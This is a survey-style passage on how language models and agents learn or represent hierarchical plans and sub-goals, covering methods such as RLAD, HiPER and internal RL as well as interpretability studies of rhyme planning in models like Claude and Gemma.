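The last row overstates what a user would get, because picking the best abstraction requires knowing which one led to the right answers. On AIME 2025, the average gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is 4.5 points (between one and two of the 30 problems), a relative improvement of 12%. Qu and colleagues report 44% in their introduction, but their table doesn't support that figure even for the best of four abstractions.

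Training on easier problems first mattered as much as anything else. Without that order, RLAD scored 37.50% with abstractions, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning without abstractions. The zero-reward rule added at most one percentage point.

More sampling doesn't explain the whole gain. With 256 solutions per problem and no abstractions, the model trained in the ordinary way solved 65% of AIME problems at least once. RLAD solved 71% with the same number of solutions, 16 from each of 16 abstractions. The difference is about two problems, but it persisted with much larger samples, where RLAD solved 87% and the ordinary model 82%.

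Prompting alone rarely produced useful abstractions. Before any training, Qu and colleagues tried several proposers on GSM8K and a variant of it, and only long, detailed abstractions from o4-mini raised accuracy consistently. The solver also had to be capable enough to use them.

The abstractions seem to affect how the solver works. Across 200 pairs of a solution and an abstraction, o4-mini judged that solutions followed the abstraction in their own prompt more often than one from another prompt. Solutions also resembled each other less when they came from different abstractions. This comparison comes close to testing what happens when one valid plan is swapped for another. It isn't conclusive, because the solver tends to repeat an abstraction's wording (it calls the abstraction a "cheatsheet"), and a judge may mistake shared vocabulary for a shared method.

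The trained proposer's abstractions also helped o4-mini, a solver it had never trained with, raising that model's accuracy from 80.38% to 85.83%. However, the proposer first learned from abstractions that o4-mini had written, so its own abstractions may suit o4-mini unusually well.

A different experiment gives evidence that abstractions can be reused. o4-mini wrote ten abstractions for each of 37 classification tasks, such as spotting phishing websites, and each abstraction was used for all of that task's test examples. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 50% without an abstraction to 68% on average with one. These abstractions came from prompting, not from RLAD's training. The trained proposer writes new abstractions for every problem, and Qu and colleagues don't count how often the same idea recurs.

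RLAD does worst on the first test, whether decomposition appears unprompted. A program calls the proposer for every problem. When given no abstractions, the trained solver was only 0.1 to 1.9 points more accurate than a solver trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When Qu and colleagues tried to train a single model to both propose abstractions and solve problems, it quickly lost the ability to propose them.

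### Keeping or switching a sub-goal

RLAD's solver receives its abstraction before it starts, but an agent in a household game has to change its sub-goal as it finds things. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to do this. At every turn the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then a sub-goal, then a command for the game. If it chose KEEP, it copies the previous sub-goal.

Let $s_t$ be the state at turn $t$, $o_t$ the sub-goal and $a_t$ the command, and let $q_t$ be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP. The probability of what the model writes is then

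$$\pi(q_t \mid s_t, o_{t-1}) \;\cdot\; \pi(o_t \mid s_t)^{q_t} \;\cdot\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t, o_t)$$

When the model keeps its sub-goal, the exponent turns the middle factor into 1, since copying involves no choice. The formula is close to the definition of an option, with the first factor corresponding to the probability of stopping and the last to the option's policy. But a sub-goal here can be any text, whereas older systems chose from a fixed list.

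In one ALFWorld game, the task was to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. The trained model took ten turns.

| Turns | Sub-goal | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | "find and cool a cup" | Visit three countertops and take a cup from the last |
| 5–6 | "cool the cup and put it in a cabinet" | Go to the fridge and cool the cup |
| 7–10 | "put the cooled cup in cabinet" | Go to a cabinet, open it and put the cup inside |

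The model switches sub-goals between real stages of the task, but the wording of the sub-goals seems to describe those stages only loosely. It drops "find and cool a cup" as soon as it has the cup, before cooling it. It drops the second sub-goal, which mentions the cabinet, while still at the fridge.

### Credit within and across segments

A segment is a run of turns with the same sub-goal. Like PPO, HiPER trains a second model to predict reward, called a critic, but this one makes two kinds of estimate. $V^{\text{high}}$ is the reward it expects when the agent is about to choose a new sub-goal, and $V^{\text{low}}$ is the reward it expects if the agent continues with its present one. In the simplest case, the credit for a command is

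$$A^{\text{low}}_t = R_{\text{segment}} + V^{\text{high}}(s_{\text{next}}) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_t)$$

where $R_{\text{segment}}$ is the reward from turn $t$ to the end of the segment and $s_{\text{next}}$ is the state at the next switch.

Suppose a game gives a reward of 10 for success, and the critic predicts a return of 5 at the first turn and 7 once the agent has the cup. The first command then gets a credit of $0 + 7 - 5 = +2$, even if the agent later drops the cup in the wrong place. GRPO would lower the probability of the whole search if the game ended badly. Unlike the command, the choice of sub-goal gets credit for all the reward from then until the end of the game, minus the critic's prediction.

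The decision to switch has its own formula,

$$A^{\text{switch}}_t = (q_t - \beta_t)\,\big(V^{\text{high}}(s_t) - V^{\text{low}}(s_t, o_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\beta_t$ is the model's current probability of switching. If that is 0.2 and a new sub-goal is worth 2 more than the old one, SWITCH gets +1.6 and KEEP gets −0.4. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the critic's estimates are exact, the credit for commands varies no more from game to game than it does with the standard method.

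### Where HiPER's gains come from

With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HiPER completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 85.4% and 66.1% for GRPO. The best earlier method, GiGPO, which also gives credit to individual steps, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for GRPO.

Some of this comes from the output format. Peng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method twice, once in ReAct's format and once in HiPER's. The figures are percentages of ALFWorld tasks completed.

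| Training | ReAct format | HiPER's format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

Prompting a small model to state sub-goals, without training it, made it perform worse. With training, the sub-goal format raised the score of PPO, the algorithm closest to HiPER's, by 13 points, and HiPER's hierarchical credit assignment added another 14. GRPO gained nothing from the format. HiPER leads GiGPO by 4.2 points, which is about how much GiGPO's own results varied between runs.

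Peng and colleagues emphasise the gains on tasks with several stages, such as finding two objects and putting both away. HiPER completed 91.3% of these and GiGPO 76.4%. But GiGPO reached 92.9% when it used HiPER's format, so the gain on these tasks seems to come from stating the sub-goal rather than from the new way of assigning credit.

HiPER also penalizes the model slightly each time it writes KEEP, to stop it from holding one sub-goal for the whole game. Without the penalty, success fell from 95.3% to 76.6%, below PPO with the same format. This result counts against Peng and colleagues' suggestion that the model acquires its planning from outcome rewards alone, because the outcome reward shaped the sub-goals only after the researchers had penalized keeping them.

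HiPER's single model kept writing sub-goals, whereas RLAD's stopped writing abstractions, probably because HiPER's prompt requires a sub-goal at every turn. This requirement also means that HiPER can't pass the first test. The games came from the six kinds used in training, so they provide little evidence about transfer to new combinations. No one replaced a sub-goal mid-game to see whether the commands changed.

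A separate planner isn't necessarily better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, trained models to write code while solving math problems and to decide when to run it. A model that made this decision itself, by writing a special token, did better than one with an external controller. However, the decision is only about timing and doesn't involve choosing a sub-goal.

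### Planners that stop planning

HiPER's penalty addresses a common problem. In *Policy-Guided Stepwise Action Planning for Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined it in several systems where a planner chooses the kind of reasoning step, such as analysis or verification, and an executor writes it. On GSM8K, a prompted planner repeated a step in about 11% of problems. A planner that retrieves stored plans used the same sequence of steps for 75.1% of problems, and a planner trained by imitation used one sequence for 77.6%. With a seven-billion-parameter executor, all three planners averaged 76–79% accuracy across five sets of problems, compared with 83.8% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with examples.

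Zhou and colleagues' own system, PG-HAP, chooses among nine kinds of step after reading the work so far. Reinforcement learning changes only a small layer on top of the planner, and the executor stays fixed, so any gain from training must come from better choices. Two devices keep the choices from collapsing. One is a hand-written table of which steps may follow which. The other is a bonus for unusual sequences. If $c$ of the $N$ attempts at a question use the same sequence, each of them earns 0.1 times

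$$u = 1 - \frac{c-1}{N-1}$$

so eight identical attempts earn no bonus, while an attempt with a sequence of its own earns the full 0.1.

Without the table of permitted steps, the planner chose to reason directly and then answer in 98.79% of GSM8K problems. Its use of what Zhou and colleagues call structured decomposition fell from 68.54% of problems to 0.30%. The 68.54% seems to include every solution that began by analysing the problem, since only 9.4% used the step that splits it up.

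Accuracy fell only from 92.04% to 91.43%, or about eight problems out of 1,319. This executor could solve grade-school problems nearly as well without a plan, so the outcome reward did not encourage the planner to keep planning. With a weaker, three-billion-parameter executor, the planner instead collapsed into repeating steps, which it did in 96.3% of problems, and accuracy fell by three points.

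The choice of steps affects the result. With the seven-billion-parameter executor, choosing permitted steps at random gave 84.51% on GSM8K, and using the best single sequence for every problem gave 89.16%. PG-HAP scored 92.04%, but Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish this from the 91.28% for chain of thought with exemplars in their own test. On harder competition problems, PG-HAP did about two points worse than chain of thought, perhaps because breaking a long derivation into separate steps interrupts it.

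Zhou and colleagues also trained the planner on everyday-knowledge questions and tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The planner scored 34.34% and chain of thought scored 31.30%, a difference of six questions. Zhou and colleagues take this small gain as a sign of general planning skill.

Zenkner and colleagues saw a worse collapse in August 2026, when they trained the decomposer for their list problems on the solver's feedback alone. During training, only 2–9% of the decomposer's predictions matched the reference sub-goals, and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. They ran this experiment only once.

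The failure on test tasks is the serious problem, not the low match rate, since the successful version, which learned from both, also departed from the reference sub-goals more often than not. The reward measured the probability the solver assigned to the correct code at each step, which is much more detailed feedback than a right or wrong at the end. The decomposer still settled on degenerate sub-goals that happened to work with the solver in training.

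Solver feedback did help on unfamiliar tasks when the reference sub-goals were restored. Zenkner and colleagues tested their decomposers, without retraining, on 129 list problems from a benchmark designed to study how people learn rules. The decomposer trained with solver feedback solved 42.3%, compared with 33.0% for the one trained only by imitation. Solver feedback brought no gain on text-editing tasks where the order of the steps is fixed and the decomposer has nothing to choose.

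### Credit for separate skills

Another approach leaves planning to the model and splits up the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents attempting a science experiment in a text game. One fails to gather all the equipment, and the other gathers it but misreads the results. Both get a reward of 0.4, so GRPO treats the two attempts alike.

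Terzolo and colleagues wrote a fixed list of sub-tasks for each benchmark. After an attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on each sub-task and names the turn that decided it. The program then divides the attempt's reward $R$ according to the grades $g$:

$$r_k = R\,\frac{g_k - 1}{\sum_j (g_j - 1)}$$

If the second agent gets a 5 for gathering and a 2 for interpretation, its reward of 0.4 splits into 0.32 for gathering and 0.08 for interpretation. The first agent has the grades reversed, so it gets 0.08 and 0.32. Gathering and interpretation both average 0.20 across the two agents, which puts the second agent 0.12 above average on gathering and 0.12 below on interpretation. Training applies each difference mostly to the tokens around the deciding turn. Since the grades only divide up the reward, the model can't increase its total by grading itself generously.

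This raised the score by 11.5 points over GRPO on ScienceWorld, where games last up to 30 turns, and by 9.8 points on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling through the ice. It made no clear difference on HotpotQA or on writing research reports. Terzolo and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. Their HotpotQA agent has five turns and one search tool, and its sub-tasks tend to succeed or fail together, so splitting the reward adds little information.

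The split accounts for only part of the 11.5 points, because the method also has the model retry failed attempts and learn from successful retries, which plain GRPO doesn't do. The reported confidence interval, 9.8 to 13.3 points, reflects uncertainty from the choice of test tasks but not variation between training runs. The sub-tasks are skills that people listed in advance, so the model learns to perform them better but doesn't learn to find them.

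### Handing sub-tasks to other calls

Models can also pass a sub-task to a fresh call that receives only the information it needs, as the handlers in Khot and colleagues' prompt library did. A recursive language model, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed in 2025, stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment. The model itself writes the code that searches or splits the input and calls a language model on the pieces, then combines the answers.

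This recursive method started as a way of prompting existing models. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on records of a larger model working recursively, and the fine-tuned model did better than the original with only the prompt. This is distillation, so it doesn't show that the small model would have found a way to divide work on its own.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator of the agent swarm in its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026. The orchestrator divides a task into parts that can run at the same time and starts a sub-agent for each. The sub-agents' parameters stay fixed during this training, so the orchestrator gets credit for dividing the work well and not for improvements in the sub-agents.

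Moonshot had the same problem as Peng's and Zhou's groups. The orchestrator tended to do everything itself, one step after another. Training therefore starts with a bonus for parallel work and gradually withdraws it. If the orchestrator still divides tasks after the bonus is gone, dividing them probably improves its performance. This is harder to argue for HiPER, because its penalty on KEEP stays in place throughout training.

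A sub-agent that receives only its assignment doesn't see the original task, so changing the assignment would almost certainly change its work. The causal test is therefore easier to pass here than in a single stream of text, but only for the sub-agents' work. The orchestrator writes the final answer and could still do so without using their reports.

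## Evidence of plans in a model's internal activity, 2024–2026

An orchestrator's assignments and the sub-goals in a reasoning model's chain of thought are text that anyone can read. A model might also plan part of its later output without writing the plan down. Any such plan would have to be in its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token.

### Reading activations and changing them

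A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations. If the activations for one token in one layer form the vector $h$, a typical probe computes

$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

which gives a probability for each possible answer, such as each word that could end the next line of a poem. If the probe does well on texts it hasn't seen, the activations contain that information.

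In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations while it runs and then look at what it writes. Patching replaces some activations with those from a run on a different text. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards a particular word or idea.

Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's output many tokens ahead, although the task needs no planning. Probes also find information that has no effect, such as the repeated digits that a classifier could detect in HRM's states.

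Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for a plan. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must cause it both to write the word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this wouldn't count as backward planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly assumes that a real plan affects the tokens leading up to the planned one.

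### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

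To examine the model, they trained a partial copy of it built from 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed these features in the original model:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and also changed the words before it, dropping the comparison with "like a".
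- When they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar", according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*.
- When they suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green", the line could end in "green", but only if they made the change at the line break.

They also added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. For instance, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night". These interventions meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, at least in the poems where they worked.

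How often the model plans like this is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their method missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they describe are the method's successes.

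### Preparation or by-product

A model's activations can predict later tokens for two reasons, which *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and that information also happens to help predict later ones.

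Myopic training can help distinguish pre-caching, in which a model computes information at one token specifically to help predict later ones, from breadcrumbs, in which information computed for the current prediction also happens to help later ones. Ordinary training adjusts the calculation at each token partly to improve later predictions. Myopic training removes that influence, so a model that relies on pre-caching should perform worse under it. Experiments with small models like GPT-2 pointed to breadcrumbs, with little pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

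*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Google's Gemma 2. A simple predictor used the model's activations to guess up to five tokens further ahead. The features that seemed to come from pre-caching contributed less to these guesses than the features that directly helped predict the next token.

That experiment used general text, which rarely calls for a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared general text with rhyming couplets. On general text, probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies did. In the couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better.

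How far ahead a model's activations hold information also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also held information about much later ones. Like a probe, the paper's method measures what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

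### How far ahead open models plan

In the simplest case, a model plans one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it.

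When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for words like "accountant" to zero, the models became less likely to write "an". In cases the models had got wrong, making these features five times as strong made the correct "an" much more likely, even in the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. Freezing the models' other features weakened both effects, so the planned word seems to influence the choice of "an" partly through intermediate steps.

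Couplets require a longer plan, and the Qwen3 models showed less planning in them. Near the end of the second line, the larger models used the end of the first to find the sound they had to match. Steering the larger models changed the rhyme to a new sound about 40% of the time, but the words before the rhyme didn't make the new sound easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward but not backward in couplets.

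In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found more planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They made a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for lines with one rhyme from those for lines with another. Given the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

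Researchers tested backward planning by deleting the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in the missing word. It supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards it. Lines written while the model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

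The disagreement may come partly from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on when they compared the two versions of a line. The steering supplied the new rhyme in both cases, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so their test is more sensitive.

However, the steering worked on all 23 models only when applied at the last word of the first line. Changing a model's representation of that word is much like changing the word in the prompt. It can show that the rhyme influences the whole second line, but the model might be using the first line repeatedly instead of planning an ending. Steering at the line break would be better evidence that the model chose an ending in advance, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

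Ma and Rui examined this difference directly by patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the largest model of each family they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. The patching results differed from the probe results.

| Model | Effect of patching the line break | Effect of patching the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Up to 63% of lines took the other rhyme | Strong in early layers, then falls sharply around layer 30 |
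| Qwen3, 32 billion | Near zero in every layer | Strong throughout |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Near zero in every layer | Strong throughout |

Someone using only probes would have concluded that all three models had a plan at the line break. In Gemma 3, five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other two models is too large to be noise.

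Even the positive results are not evidence of a general planner. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 used different attention heads for rhymes and for choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen likewise expect models to learn planning task by task. They suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text always supplies the correct earlier words. In reinforcement learning, a model must continue from its own earlier words, so it may face more pressure to plan, though they didn't test this.

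### Sub-goals in networks that predict actions

A planned rhyme is a single word, but a sub-goal has to guide many actions before the next one replaces it. In December 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues at Google looked for such sub-goals in small networks they trained from scratch.

The networks learned to control two simulated agents. One moves around a 7×7 grid with walls and eight coloured cells. The other, a four-legged robot called the ant, walks between four coloured areas by moving its eight joints. In each task, the agent must visit certain colours in a fixed order, and stepping on the wrong colour ends the attempt. A sub-goal is a pair of colours in the grid and a single colour for the ant.

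The training data were records of expert agents at work, with no rewards and no labels for the sub-goals. The network learned to predict the expert's next action and, to a lesser extent, what the agent would observe next. The tests then used new tasks:

| | Sub-goals in each training task | Sub-goals in the test task |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3 | 6 |
| Ant | 3 | 4 |

The sub-goals also came in a new order. In both test tasks, none of the transitions between sub-goals occur in the training tasks.

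A probe could partly read the current sub-goal from the grid network's activations, with accuracy rising from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle. The probe also became more confident as the agent took more steps, which makes sense because an agent's first moves towards red may be the same as its first moves towards green.

Next came the intervention. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network's parameters and trained one controller for each sub-goal, using labels for now. If $e_t$ is the vector of activations in a chosen layer at step $t$, the controller is a matrix $U_t$ that changes it by the rule

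$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + U_t e_t$$

With the "blue" controller on, for instance, the network keeps choosing actions that take the ant to blue, around any walls in the way. Switching the controllers on in the right order solved the longer, recombined tasks with a high success rate. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although a probe could also read the sub-goal in every later layer.

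### Finding the sub-goals without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the labels and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the controllers itself. At every step it proposes a code $\tilde z_t$, a list of eight numbers, and mixes it with the previous code:

$$z_t = \beta_t\,\tilde z_t + (1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}$$

Another part of the metacontroller turns $z_t$ into the matrix $U_t$. When the switch $\beta_t$ is 0, the old controller stays on, and when it is 1, a new one takes over. The switch acts as the stopping rule does in an option.

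The metacontroller learned by helping the frozen network predict the expert's actions, with a penalty on the amount of information in its codes. During training, its proposals could draw on the whole record, including the agent's later actions. The switch used only the past, so it would still work on new tasks.

The switch learned to jump to nearly 1 when the agent changed sub-goals and to stay near 0 otherwise, although nothing in the training explicitly required it to stay at 0 most of the time. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match with the true sub-goals as essentially perfect.

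Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether the codes could be reused. They collected codes that had led the ant to a certain colour, then switched them on 30 steps into runs in other layouts. The ant reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a move from one colour to another that never occurred in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes do carry over, but most attempts still failed, which the researchers attribute partly to noise in how they sampled the codes.

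### Reinforcement learning over controllers

In the final stage, called internal RL, a new policy learns which code to choose while everything else stays frozen. It chooses only when the switch signals a change. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it completes the whole sequence and 0 otherwise.

This makes the search much smaller. An ant run can last 500 steps with eight joint movements at each, so ordinary reinforcement learning has up to 4,000 numbers to vary. If the switch fires once for each of the four sub-goals, internal RL has 32 to vary. With fewer choices, it is also easier to tell which ones led to the reward.

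Ordinary reinforcement learning, with an algorithm much like GRPO, started from the same pretrained network. That network had only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the test task by varying its actions at random, so the algorithm almost never had a success to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues plot the success rates over a million attempts but don't state final figures. For the ant, they scale the rates to the expert's 70% success rate.

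| Method | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|
| Internal RL | High success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on actions | Fails |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step | Relatively high success at first, but no lasting improvement |
| Internal RL after training both networks together | Stays near zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method for finding sub-goals | Stays near zero |

The version with a new code at every step found some rewards but couldn't learn from them, so keeping each code for many steps matters, as well as having codes.

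The near-zero result for training both networks together is more surprising. With most settings, the jointly trained metacontroller switched once at the start and never again. Presumably the main network adapted until a single code could describe the whole run, which is close to the collapse that Liu warns of. In the ant experiment, joint training started from the pretrained network, so pretraining wasn't enough without freezing the parameters afterwards.

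The sub-goals in these results are closer to lasting abstractions than anything found in the rhyme studies. They developed without labels, worked in new layouts and new orders, and changed behaviour when switched on. But the pretrained network by itself repeated the kinds of sequence in its training data. Combining the sub-goals in new ways took a second network and further training.

The tasks were a grid world and a simulated robot, not language, and the researchers built them from clear-cut sub-goals. Ordinary text lacks such clear boundaries, and a math solution can mix several sub-goals in one sentence. The metacontroller also worked better the more closely its training examples followed an ideal route. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their setup was controlled, and name reasoning in language models as a promising next step.

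### Internal codes in language models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct extension of this method to language models, but two related systems train models to choose internal codes. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to codes in a model that handles images and text. As in Kobayashi and colleagues' work, a network that has access to what comes next assigns the codes during training, and a policy later learns to choose them without that access. But the policy chooses a code for every token, much like the version of internal RL that failed to learn.

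In *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026), a language model learns to choose from a set of codes that steer its activations, while also learning what each code does. With little training data, this method matched or outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. Removing particular codes affected particular sub-tasks.
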